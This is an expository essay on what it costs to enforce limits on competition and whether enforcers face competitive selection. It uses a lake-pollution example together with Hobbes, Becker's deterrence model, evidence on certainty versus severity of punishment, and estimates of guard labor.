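# The cost of enforcing limits on competition, and whether enforcers face competitive selection themselves

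## Why limits on competition need enforcers

Rivals often compete in ways that leave all of them worse off. Fishing fleets empty a sea that could have fed every crew indefinitely, and factories on one lake save money by dumping waste until each of them pays more for clean water. A limit on competition is a rule against a practice that gives an advantage to each rival who uses it but leaves all of them worse off if they all use it. Rivals may agree on such a rule, sincerely want it, and still break it, because each does best by using the practice while the others abstain. The rule therefore needs an enforcer, which is any person, agency, group or state that watches for breaches and punishes them. Philosophers, economists, biologists and students of international relations have all asked what enforcers cost and whether they stay loyal to the rule.

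The definition is based only on the rivals' own interests, so it covers a price-fixing pact among bakers as well as a fishing quota. The bakers' customers would benefit if enforcement of the pact failed.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with the professional ice hockey players who, in 1969, would not adopt helmets individually. Many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives an example with higher stakes. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farming communities outgrew foraging ones and took their territory, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than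 foragers. Nobody at the time could have enforced a ban on farming. Assadi argues that competition could again lead to a world that almost no one would have chosen, unless a world government or a strong pact among states forbids the practices that lead there, or defence becomes so easy that communities can ignore their rivals.

### A hundred producers

Suppose a hundred producers share a lake, and a limit forbids them to dump untreated waste. If they all obey it, each earns 10 a year. Because treatment is expensive, breaking the limit adds 4 to a producer's own income, whatever the others do. But if they all break it, each earns only 6.

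Suppose also that every breach does the same harm. A producer who breaks the limit alone earns 14, and one who breaks it along with the other 99 earns 6, so those 99 breaches together cost him 8, or about 0.08 apiece. Seen from the other side, one breach puts 4 in the breaker's pocket and takes 8 from the other 99 producers combined. If m of the others break the limit, then:

- a producer who keeps it earns 10 − 8m/99;
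- a producer who breaks it earns 14 − 8m/99.

A lone keeper among 99 breakers earns 2.

This is what Schelling called a multiperson prisoner's dilemma. Everyone faces the same two options and the same payoffs, and one option is better for the chooser whatever the rest do. But everyone gains when more of the others choose the other option, restraint, and if at least some number k of people restrain themselves, where k is greater than one, they do better than if nobody had. On the lake k is 51. With 51 keepers and 49 breakers, each keeper earns 6.04 and each breaker earns 10.12, compared with the 6 each would earn if nobody kept the limit. With 50 keepers, each keeper earns only 5.96. A voluntary club of keepers can therefore benefit its members even if some people don't join, but any member would earn 4 more by leaving. Schelling adds that in whaling the number of unrestrained outsiders probably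 matters more than the size of the club, because if enough ships hunt without limit, restrained crews can't come out ahead however many there are.

The hundred producers earn 1,000 together under the limit and 600 without it. The limit is worth 400 a year, or 4 a head, and enforcement that costs more than this is not worth having. (It is an accident of these figures that a breach also gains 4.)

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that voluntary restraint cannot last, even if most people are honourable and would keep a limit with no one watching. He was writing about family size. If only some parents respond to appeals for restraint, those who ignore the appeals leave more children, and the disposition to respond dwindles with each generation, whether it passes through genes or through upbringing. Hardin thought the same of any appeal to conscience in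 a commons. The argument is stronger for firms than for families, because children often reject their parents' views. On the lake, a producer who keeps the limit always earns 4 less than one who breaks it. If earnings decide who expands and who closes, the honourable producers disappear even if none of them changes his mind. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected.

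### Hobbes's argument for a common power

The classic argument for that remedy, that agreements need force behind them, comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 13, he argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others. They therefore have equal hope of getting what they want, and two people who want something that only one can have become enemies. Each then has reason to strike first, even if he wants only to be safe. Because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than safety requires, those who would otherwise "be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" could not survive for long on defence alone, so they must expand too. The result is war, by which Hobbes means a standing readiness to fight rather than constant battle. In that condition people do not plant or build,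 because they do not expect to keep what they produce.

In chapter 14, Hobbes argues that reason offers a way out if each person gives up his claim to everything, provided the others do so too. But whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, "because the bonds of words are too weak", and would only hand himself to his enemy. Hobbes thinks pride in keeping one's word is too rare to hold people to their promises. Most people fear God less than they fear other men, and among near-equals nobody knows whom to fear until after the battle. So any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that rests on trust, unless a common power has enough force to compel both parties. In chapter 15, he adds that the threatened punishment must be greater than the benefit expected from the breach. In the lake example, that means a loss of more than 4.

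In chapter 17 of Leviathan, Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and argues that people can be secure only if they all confer their power and strength on one man or one assembly. A small alliance gives no security, he argues, because a slight addition to the other side is enough to defeat it. A large group in which each person follows his own judgement will quarrel over how to use its strength, and a union formed for one war falls apart when the common enemy is gone. Bees and ants live together without government, but Hobbes says this is because their private and common good coincide, while people measure themselves against one another.

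The lake is in one respect a harder case than the one Hobbes describes. His reluctant promiser mainly lacks assurance, and once he has good security that others will comply, he has reason to comply too. But a producer who is certain that the other 99 will treat their waste still gains 4 by dumping his own. Reassurance is therefore not enough, and the enforcer has to change what he gains by dumping. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) defines successful enforcement as making illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

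The argument is weakest where it moves from the need for punishment to the need for a single power that holds all the force. Hobbes supplies a counterexample. He imagines a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he gains by it, and answers that no confederacy would knowingly accept such a man and that he would perish if left alone. Exclusion is a punishment, and the confederates inflict it without a sovereign. Hurwicz notes that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner share Hobbes's emphasis on enforcement but reject his view that it must come from outside the group.

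### Locke's reply

Hobbes put his sovereign above the law. He reasoned in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* that a ruler who can repeal any law can free himself from it at will, and so was never bound by it. John Locke attacked absolute monarchy on this point in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He agreed that people need a common judge with the force to back its judgements, since those who judge their own cases favour themselves. But an absolute ruler and his subjects have no judge between them, so they are still in the state of nature, except that the ruler now holds everybody's weapons. Locke granted that such a ruler will stop his subjects from harming one another, as a farmer does with his working animals because he profits from them. But people who accept this bargain, he wrote in section 93, guard against polecats and foxes but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by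 lions". Locke's answer was to place lawmaking in collective bodies whose members live under the laws they make.

Part of this disagreement is about how much the sovereign takes and how well producers would do without one. If a sovereign keeps the lake clean and takes 3 from each producer, each is left with 7, which is better than the 6 they would get with no limit and no sovereign. If the sovereign takes 5, each is left with 5, which is worse. Hobbes could reply that 6 is far too high for life without government. He describes that life as having no farming, no trade and continual fear, which would put the figure close to zero and make producers better off under almost any sovereign.

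The exchange raises two questions. The first is what enforcement costs, including both the resources used for watching, judging and punishing and what everyone else spends on complying, evading or guarding themselves. The second is what keeps enforcers to their task. This problem is older than Hobbes, and the Roman poet Juvenal expressed it by asking who will guard the guards. It gets harder when enforcers have rivals of their own, as did Hobbes's kings, whom he compared to gladiators facing one another across their borders.

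### Selection among enforcers

If those who keep a limit can lose out to those who break it, strict enforcers might lose out to lax ones. Whether they do is a question about selection. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Lewontin pointed out that anything from molecules to whole communities can meet these conditions, and that inheritance may be cultural. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

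Agencies and states seldom have offspring, so the last condition needs loosening. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes a wider definition that replaces reproduction with the persistence of a pattern over time. Under this definition, enforcers face competitive selection when they differ in some trait, some survive or grow because of that difference, and the successful trait persists because its holders keep it or newcomers copy it. Growth by luck does not count. A lone enforcer with no rivals also falls outside the definition. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould raised much the same objection to the idea that the living Earth is a product of natural selection, because there is only one Earth.

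An enforcer can also turn lax simply because laxity pays. That is a response to incentives, and it differs from selection even where the results look identical. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, separates the two:

change in the average trait = Cov(wᵢ/w, zᵢ) + E(δᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait of enforcer i, wᵢ is the enforcer's growth, w is the average growth, and δᵢ is the change in the trait within that enforcer. In the full version, each δᵢ is weighted by growth. The covariance measures how much growth and the trait vary together, and it is the part of the change due to selection. The other term covers changes within the enforcers. Economists have used the equation to model the evolution of firms, as *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes, and *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies it to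 the rules of online communities. The 2022 paper labels everything outside the covariance "stochastic", which is misleading here because that term also includes deliberate changes of policy.

Suppose there are ten inspection firms of equal size. Five punish 80 of every 100 breaches and five punish 40, so the average is 60. In one scenario, no firm changes its practices, but clients move from strict firms to lenient ones until the strict firms have lost half their business and the lenient firms have grown by half. The average, weighted by each firm's share of clients, falls to 50 entirely because of selection. In another, no clients move, but every firm notices that its paying clients prefer leniency and punishes 10 fewer breaches per 100. The average again falls to 50, this time without selection.

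Better pay rules or more scrupulous managers would help in the second history but would achieve little in the first, because scrupulous firms are the ones that shrink. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian, who argued that survival in a market depends on realised profit, regardless of the reasoning or motive behind it.

### Four ways an enforcer can fail

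Suppose the hundred producers set up an inspectorate and pay for it jointly. An enforcer is captured when it comes to serve those it polices instead of those it was set up to protect. On the lake these are the same people, so a captured inspectorate serves some producers at the expense of the rest. The twenty largest tell the inspectors that comfortable jobs await them when they retire, and the inspectors stop sampling near those twenty plants. Each of the twenty now earns about 12.5, and each of the other eighty earns about 8.4.

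An enforcer drifts when its aims or practice move away from its task even though nobody has bribed or defeated it. For example, the inspectorate starts to measure its work by the number of forms it files, because forms are easy to count. Ten years later, its staff mostly check paperwork and hardly ever test the water.

Displacement happens when an enforcer loses its clients, territory or powers to a rival. Suppose a second inspectorate offers to charge half the fee and announce its visits in advance, sixty producers switch to it, and the original inspectorate closes. A rival that caught more dumping for less money would also displace the original. Displacement is selection only when it depends on a trait of the enforcers and the winning trait lasts. Capture and drift change an enforcer from within, although captured enforcers may then outgrow honest ones.

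An enforcer that stays honest, sticks to its task and faces no rival can still fail because enforcement becomes too expensive. The producers lay hidden pipes and dump at night. To keep catching them, the inspectorate buys boats and then hires divers, and its yearly budget rises from 100 to 450. That is more than the 400 the limit is worth, so the producers stop paying.

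## What it costs to deter a violation

The amount the hundred producers must spend on an inspectorate depends on what it takes to make dumping unattractive. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In his account, a person breaks a rule when he expects to gain more from doing so than from other uses of his time and money, and lawbreakers differ from other people more in their costs and benefits than in their basic motives. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder, and it applies to the producers on the lake at least as well as to burglars.

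### Becker's calculation

Suppose that a producer cares only about his average result. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the inspectorate finds and punishes a given breach. Let f be the penalty and g the gain from the breach. The threat deters him when

p × f ≥ g

If the two sides are equal, he has no reason to prefer either course, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) assumes that he obeys.

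On the lake, g is 4. Suppose the inspectorate can collect at most 10 from any producer, because that is what his pumps and boats would fetch at auction. Then p must be at least 0.4. If a visit always reveals whether a plant has dumped, and nobody can predict the visits, 40 visits a year among the 100 plants are enough. Each visit costs 1, so the total is 40 a year, which is 4 per cent of the 1,000 that the producers together earn under the limit and 10 per cent of the 400 that the limit saves them. Since nobody dumps, there are no fines to fund the visits, and each producer has to pay a levy of 0.4.

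Becker wanted to know how much enforcement is worth buying or, as he also put it, "how many offenses should be permitted". He wrote the total loss to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do to others minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with both p and O. The last term is the cost of punishment. A share p of the offences is punished, each punishment costs the offender f, and b converts that cost into a cost to society as a whole. For a fine, b is about zero because somebody else receives the money. For prison, b is greater than one because the prisoner loses his freedom and the public pays for the guards and the building. The enforcer chooses p and f to minimize L.

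Because the producers on the lake are identical, inspection deters either all of them or none. Forty visits deter them all, and the only loss is the 40 spent on inspection. Thirty-nine visits deter nobody, so the producers lose 400 to dumping and another 39 to inspection. The 390 in fines doesn't add to the loss, since it only moves money from some producers to others.

Now suppose that ten of the plants are old and expensive to clean up, so their owners gain 7 by dumping, and that the inspectors cannot tell which ten these are. Each breach costs the other producers 8, so a breach by an old plant causes a net loss of only 1. With 40 visits, the ten old plants dump and the other ninety do not, for a total net loss of 10. Stopping the ten would require raising the detection probability to 0.7, which takes another 30 visits. Those visits would cost 30 to prevent a net loss of 10, so the best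 policy is to tolerate these breaches. Polinsky and Shavell show that this holds generally when offenders pay fines and their gains vary. An offender whose gain almost equals the harm he does causes little net loss, but the inspections needed to stop him cost as much as any others.

Some writers object to counting offenders' gains as a benefit when setting enforcement policy. If those gains are left out, the best policy is stricter. The objection is reasonable for theft, but a producer who dumps is one of the people the limit is meant to benefit, so it would be odd to ignore his gains.

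### Rare inspections and huge penalties

Visits use far more resources than fines, so the inspectorate might make fewer visits and impose larger fines. A fine of 40 would need only ten visits a year, and a fine of 400 would need one. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about averages, the loss is smallest when the probability of conviction, p, is close to zero and the punishment, f, is correspondingly enormous. He thought similar reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction. Harsh punishment appears to cost nothing, while police and judges are a visible expense. In *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control*, Carr-Hill and Stern showed that the model has no finite optimum when punishment costs nothing.

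One obstacle is that offenders can't pay more than they own, so a fine of 400 deters a producer who owns 10 no more than a fine of 10 does. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that when people are equally wealthy and indifferent to risk, the best fine is everything they own. The lake's figure of 40 visits is already based on a fine of that size. If half the producers own only 5, and the inspectors can't tell which half, the detection probability has to rise to 0.8, which doubles the number of visits to 80. At that probability, a fine of 5 is enough to deter the rich producers too. This fits *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991), which finds that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below what the richest people own and may well be below what most people own. An enforcer can also use prison, but because prison is expensive,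 Polinsky and Shavell would use it only after fines have reached their maximum.

Mistakes are a further difficulty. Suppose an inspector wrongly clears a guilty producer with probability a and wrongly convicts an innocent one with probability c. Polinsky and Shavell show that the condition for deterrence becomes

(1 − a − c) × p × f ≥ g

Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence because a dumper may escape the fine even when inspected. Wrongful convictions also weaken it, because a producer who may be fined anyway has less reason to obey. If each error happens a tenth of the time, deterring dumping in the lake takes 50 visits a year instead of 40, and five producers who kept the limit are wrongly fined 10 each every year. With a fine of 400, if anyone could pay it, innocent producers would still lose 50 a year on average, but the whole fine would fall on one producer about every eight years and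 ruin it.

Most people would pay to avoid a gamble like that. Those who obey a law usually far outnumber those who break it, and Polinsky and Shavell argue that sparing them the risk can justify a much lower fine. Becker conceded in 1968 that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so raising f can lower p. In a later lecture he added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. If tests are error-prone and many producers are poor, an inspectorate would have to visit every plant every year, at a cost of 100, or a quarter of what the limit is worth.

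Maximum penalties for minor offences also leave no harsher penalty for worse ones. In 1970 the economist George Stigler gave the example of a thief who would lose a hand for a trivial theft and so might as well take $5,000. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the threat that stops an offender from going further. Suppose the inspectorate can afford only 30 visits, and a producer gains 2 by dumping half his waste or 4 by dumping all of it. If the fine is 10 either way, he expects to pay 3, so he dumps everything and comes out 1 ahead. If the fine for dumping half is only 3 and the fine for dumping everything stays at 10, he expects to pay 0.9 for dumping half and comes out 1.1 ahead, so he dumps half.

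Polinsky and Shavell point out that light penalties for small breaches may tempt people who would otherwise have obeyed. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) studied an enforcer who must watch small and large breaches at the same rate. They concluded that among less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

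### Evidence on certainty and severity

Becker's idea of using fewer inspections and larger penalties works only if the larger penalty makes up for the smaller chance of receiving it. He knew in 1968 that offenders seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he took this as a sign that they like risk.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. Two of them examine whether young people offend less once they are old enough for adult courts, which give heavier sentences. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary found no clear drop in offending at 18. Using a national survey, Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.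 Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig studied a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that gave much longer sentences to felons who used guns. They compared adults with juveniles in Richmond, and the city with others where homicide trends had been similar, and found no apparent effect.

The other two studies did find effects. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction brings 25 years or more in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower in the group with two strikes, though the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomised trial on people who owed court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay.

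Nagin infers that the severity of punishment has diminishing returns. A few days in jail deter much better than nothing, while extra years on a long sentence add little or nothing. One likely reason is that the extra years come last, and people give little weight to the distant future. Another may be that much of the punishment comes with the arrest, after which an offender can lose his job and his family's respect whatever the court decides. Nagin therefore holds that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

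In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø used a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database to compare registered and unregistered offenders. Registration reduced reoffending over the following year by up to 42 per cent. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the detection probability cuts crime by more than 2 per cent. At that rate, better detection also reduces the number of people to punish, because offences fall by a larger percentage than the detection probability rises. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review of two decades of economic research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively argue for shortening sentences and spending the savings on police.

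This evidence rules out combining rare inspections with severe punishments more firmly than it rules out higher fines, because it mostly concerns long prison sentences and individuals, many of them young. A fine has no distant years for an offender to discount, and a firm with an accountant is more like Becker's calculating offender than a teenage car thief is. Fines are often far below what offenders could pay. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that an American who underpaid his income tax in 1995 could expect to pay back about two cents for every dollar he kept, because the tax authority audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns and usually added a penalty of 20 per cent. They argue that doubling such fines would allow large savings on enforcement without weakening deterrence. On the lake the fine is already at its ceiling, so any further deterrence has to come from visits.

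### Why a believed threat is cheap

Tyler (2024) emphasises in *Perceptual Deterrence* that people can respond only to the risk they perceive. Their beliefs about that risk can make the same limit cheap or expensive to enforce. In *When Brute Force Fails*, the policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005) imagines 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 ticket by parking in a lot meant for shoppers. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 commuters park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket and an expected loss of $3, which is less than the $10 fee. If all of them park legally, anyone who tries the shoppers' lot is sure to get a ticket. With the same attendant and fine, everyone parking illegally and everyone parking legally are therefore both stable outcomes.

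The tipping point is at 300 violators, where the chance of a ticket is one in three and the expected loss is $10. If fewer than 300 people park illegally, they do worse than those who pay, and their number falls. If more than 300 do, the chance of a ticket is low enough that others join them.

Moving from the bad state to the good one takes a temporary increase in enforcement. Four attendants raise the chance of a ticket to 40 per cent and the expected loss to $12, so illegal parking no longer pays. When the first 200 commuters stop, the expected loss for the remaining 800 rises to $15, and more stop until hardly anyone parks illegally. One attendant, perhaps part-time, can then keep the lot under control while the other three move to the next one. Three attendants would not have been enough. They would have written 300 tickets a day, giving each commuter an expected loss of $9, and everyone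 would have kept parking illegally. Kleiman observes that among identical and perfectly rational offenders, the strictest regime inflicts the least punishment and one that is slightly too lenient inflicts the most.

The lone attendant can also deter violations without help if he concentrates his tickets in one part of the lot. He starts at the front every morning, so the first 100 cars are certain to get a ticket. Once their drivers learn this, they leave those spaces empty, and the cars behind them become certain to get a ticket instead. Warnings speed up this process. If 90 per cent of the commuters believe a notice that the lot is about to become a zero-tolerance zone, one attendant can ticket all the rest, which makes the notice true. But an agency that announces more than it can deliver teaches people to ignore its next notice. It then has to punish many people to regain the belief that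 an honest agency gets with almost no punishment.

The parking lot is an invented case, and its two stable states follow from its assumptions. Kleiman reports in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) that he and Beau Kilmer proved, under fairly minimal assumptions about behaviour, that more enforcement capacity can reduce both violations and total punishment, and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect. However, real offenders take time to notice a change, and some keep offending after it no longer benefits them, so early in a crackdown punishments multiply while behaviour barely changes. Kleiman warns that an agency that judges by these early results may abandon a policy that would have worked.

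### Establishing a limit and keeping it

Enforcement costs fall further when people obey if the enforcer spends more on punishing breaches than on looking for them. The parking attendant spends his time writing tickets, so commuters who park legally take up almost none of it. Inspectors on the lake have to visit a plant to learn whether it is clean, and a clean plant takes as long to inspect as a dirty one. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, similarly distinguish fixed costs from costs that rise with the number of offenders, and show that the fine should be higher to reflect the second kind.

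Suppose that each conviction on the lake costs the inspectorate 5, on top of 1 for the visit, and that all hundred producers are dumping when it opens. In the first year, 40 visits produce 40 convictions, for a total cost of 240. The fines more than cover this, but the inspectors and lawyers could have spent their time on something else. Once the producers are convinced and stop dumping, the cost falls to 40 a year. If the inspectorate had tried to save money by making only 20 visits a year, the producers would have faced an expected fine of 2 and gone on dumping. The inspectorate would then have spent 120 a year on visits and convictions for as long as the scheme lasted, three times what it spends when everyone keeps to the limit.

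If they can make only 20 visits, they do better to announce that the inspectors will visit only fifty named plants. Each of the fifty then faces a 0.4 probability of detection and obeys, which saves 200 a year. Polinsky and Shavell mention the similar idea of auditing only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. Unlike the parking attendants, who move on to the next lot, the inspectors cannot move on to the other fifty plants, because the first fifty would start dumping again.

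A limit on an easily seen practice can therefore come to take little effort to enforce, while a limit on a hidden one needs constant monitoring even when everyone obeys. Conservation rules often limit hidden practices. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists the difficulty of detection, scarce resources, weak political will and offenders' ingenuity among the obstacles to deterring violations.

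Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) show in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that when another policy makes smuggling more profitable, enforcement is more effective before the illegal market has grown than afterwards. Suppose treatment on the lake becomes more expensive, raising the gain from dumping from 4 to 5. Deterrence now takes 50 visits, ten more than before. If the inspectorate adds the extra visits straight away, they cost 10 a year. If it waits until all the producers are dumping, restoring the limit costs 300 in the first year.

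## How much of the economy goes to enforcement

On the lake, inspections take 40 of the 1,000 that the producers earn in a year, or 4 per cent. No figure this precise exists for a whole economy, because statistical offices do not record which workers enforce limits on competition. Economists have counted broader groups of workers, and governments publish what they spend on police, courts, prisons and armies. These estimates range from under 2 per cent of the economy to about half of it, mostly because they include different things.

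### What counts as guard labor

The best-known count is in *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004), which uses the term for workers who protect property, keep order or impose work discipline. These include supervisors, police officers, private security guards, court and prison staff, soldiers, the defence department's civilian employees and the people who make military equipment. The wide version of the count adds prisoners and the unemployed, although they do no guarding.

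The reason for including supervisors and the unemployed is a model of how employers get people to work hard. An employer cannot write a contract that fixes exactly how much effort a worker will make. He therefore sets a wage, pays supervisors to watch, and dismisses some of those who slack. Let v be what the job is worth to the worker and z what he can expect if he loses it. He raises his effort until

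cost of a little more effort = fall in the chance of dismissal × (v − z)

Suppose a worker would lose 50 if he were dismissed, and working slightly harder lowers the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points. The extra effort then saves him 1 on average, so he makes it if he would rather do that than lose 1. A producer on the lake makes the same calculation about dumping, with a fine in place of dismissal. Supervisors make dismissal depend more closely on effort, and unemployment increases the loss from dismissal because finding another job takes longer. Bowles and Jayadev therefore count the unemployed as part of the threat that keeps others working, and prisoners as part of the threat that protects property.

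Some countries seem to rely more on supervisors and less on unemployment, or the reverse. Around 2002 the United States had less than half the unemployment of Spain or Greece, and 50 per cent more supervisors. Sweden had two-fifths fewer supervisors than Norway, and an unemployment rate one and a half times as high.

### One worker in four, or one in thirty

By the wide definition, guard labor made up 26.1 per cent of the US labor force in 2002, compared with 6.0 per cent in 1890. In a later article quoted by the economics website Econlib (2007), Bowles and Jayadev round these figures to one worker in four and a fourfold rise. They add that Sweden's share is less than half that of the US.

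Both the level and the growth depend heavily on who is in the count. These shares of the US labor force follow from the 2004 figures by subtraction:

| Groups counted | 1890 | 2002 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 6.0% | 26.1% | about 4 times |
| All except the unemployed | 1.8% | 21.3% | about 12 times |
| All except the unemployed and supervisors | 1.0% | 5.6% | between 5 and 6 times |

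Supervisors account for about three-quarters of the rise in the wide measure. Their share rose from 0.8 per cent in 1890 to 1.4 per cent in 1929, then jumped to 9.8 per cent in 1948 and reached 15.7 per cent in 2002. Part of the jump may come from a change of source. For 1948 to 1989, Bowles and Jayadev used a government handbook that describes over a thousand jobs, and counted those that mainly involve supervising people. For the years before the Second World War and for 2002, they used the census category of managers and administrators. The two sources give similar shares around 1980, at 11.7 and 11.2 per cent, but that is weak evidence about how the census classified managers in 1890.

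Even for recent decades, "supervisor" has no single definition. In a 1980 survey that Bowles and Jayadev use as a check, 19.7 per cent of the labor force said they directed the work of more than one subordinate, and 15.4 per cent said they could reward or punish subordinates through pay, promotion or dismissal. Only 10.6 per cent said they did both. The choice of definition can therefore change the total by nine percentage points, which is more than the combined share of police, guards, soldiers and prisoners.

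Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labor as occupations devoted to getting work out of other people. They look at local labor markets and find that it rose from 19.5 per cent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017. They count people employed in these occupations, while the 26.1 per cent for 2002 also includes people with no job, so their figures don't continue the older series. But they confirm that the share grew substantially after the war.

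In 2014 Bowles and Jayadev published a newspaper article with different numbers. Their broadest count, according to Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living ...*, was 5.2 million Americans in 2011, made up of guards, the armed forces and weapons workers. That is 3.4 per cent of a labor force of about 154 million. The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles is a professor, quotes the article as saying that the share had risen fivefold since 1890. The two sets of figures are compatible because the 2014 article leaves out supervisors and the unemployed, so it resembles the bottom row of the table, where the share is small and the growth is a little over fivefold.

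Even this narrower count probably includes some people who don't guard anything. Quartz reports that the numbers come from the official category of protective service occupations, which includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and that private security guards make up only about a third of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists forest firefighters and fire inspectors in the category. Quartz adds that growth in the category isn't necessarily a sign of social conflict. Casinos hire surveillance staff when more people can afford to gamble, and the owners of sports arenas hire guards because they fear lawsuits.

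Without soldiers and weapons workers, the share is even smaller. *Employed full time* (2026), a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 2.85 million full-time employees in protective service occupations, including firefighters, in 2025. That is about 1.7 per cent of a labor force of roughly 170 million.

### Guards and inequality

Countries with more guard labor tend to have more unequal incomes. Bowles and Jayadev report that guard labor has a correlation of 0.91 with income inequality and 0.94 with a measure of how far a society has split into separate income groups. Petach and Wilson also find that guard labor rises with inequality among local labor markets within the United States. They find more guard labor where fewer workers belong to unions and where racial hostility is greater.

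The international correlation is based on eight countries, although Bowles and Jayadev say that adding the other advanced economies doesn't change the basic result. Four of the eight are English-speaking (Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States), and the other four are the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Any difference between the two groups, such as in labor law or welfare systems, would produce much the same pattern.

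Causation could also run in either direction. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that inequalities people regard as illegitimate are expensive to sustain, which would mean that inequality creates work for guards. But Petach and Wilson find that when the share of supervisors rises, everyone else's wages fall, which would make supervision a cause of inequality. Bowles and Jayadev write that their patterns are enough "to suggest questions, not answers", and they make no causal claim.

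The correlation has less bearing on the cost of enforcing limits than it might seem to, because the international comparison leaves out police and private guards, for lack of data, and Bowles and Jayadev attribute the association almost entirely to supervisors. Sweden is the standard example of a country that needs few guards, and its supervisors made up 4.4 per cent of the labor force, a third of the American figure. But its government spends about as much on police, courts and prisons as its neighbours do, or more.

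### Whether supervisors belong in the count

Econlib objects that Bowles and Jayadev describe guard labor as police, guards, soldiers "and others", when the others include supervisors, the largest group. It contrasts them with the economic historian Douglass North, who counted supervisors as productive because they help make property rights work, which makes production more efficient. Econlib argues that if supervisors only took what workers had produced, a firm could profit by supervising less, and workers could escape by becoming their own bosses.

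The objection only partly applies, because supervisors do raise output in the model by making people work harder. Bowles and Jayadev argue that employers use too much supervision and too little pay. Suppose an employer can get the same effort with either 100 in wages and 10 in supervision, or 108 in wages and 4 in supervision. He chooses the first, because it costs him 110 instead of 112. But the second uses fewer of society's resources, because the extra 8 in wages only moves from the employer to the workers, while supervision takes up people who could have done something else. No firm can profit by cutting supervision, even though there is too much of it.

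American truck drivers became their own bosses where they could. An owner-driver pays for his own fuel and repairs, so nobody has to stop him from speeding. Owner-drivers competed successfully with company fleets on the routes where the interests of companies and hired drivers differed most. In the 1980s companies installed devices that recorded each truck's speed and idle time. Their hired drivers slowed down, and the owner-drivers lost much of their market. Bowles and Jayadev point out that many workers cannot become their own bosses because they lack the money to buy the equipment.

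North's side of the argument is stronger on what supervisors do. Bowles and Jayadev concede that foremen also solve technical problems, which is productive work. They are puzzled that rich countries have so many supervisors relative to their unemployed, and suggest as one explanation that supervisors there spend time on training and problem-solving. If that is right, the wide measure overstates guard labor most in the richest countries, including the United States.

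There is another reason to leave most supervisors out of an estimate of what it costs to limit competition. An employee who slacks gains at his employer's expense, and his fellow workers may be no worse off. He breaks an agreement, but not a limit on competition. In a fishing crew that divides the catch equally, however, each member gains by resting while the others haul the nets, and all of them earn less if everybody rests. A foreman whom the crew hires to prevent this does enforce a limit on competition. Probably only a small part of the 15.7 per cent works under arrangements like that.

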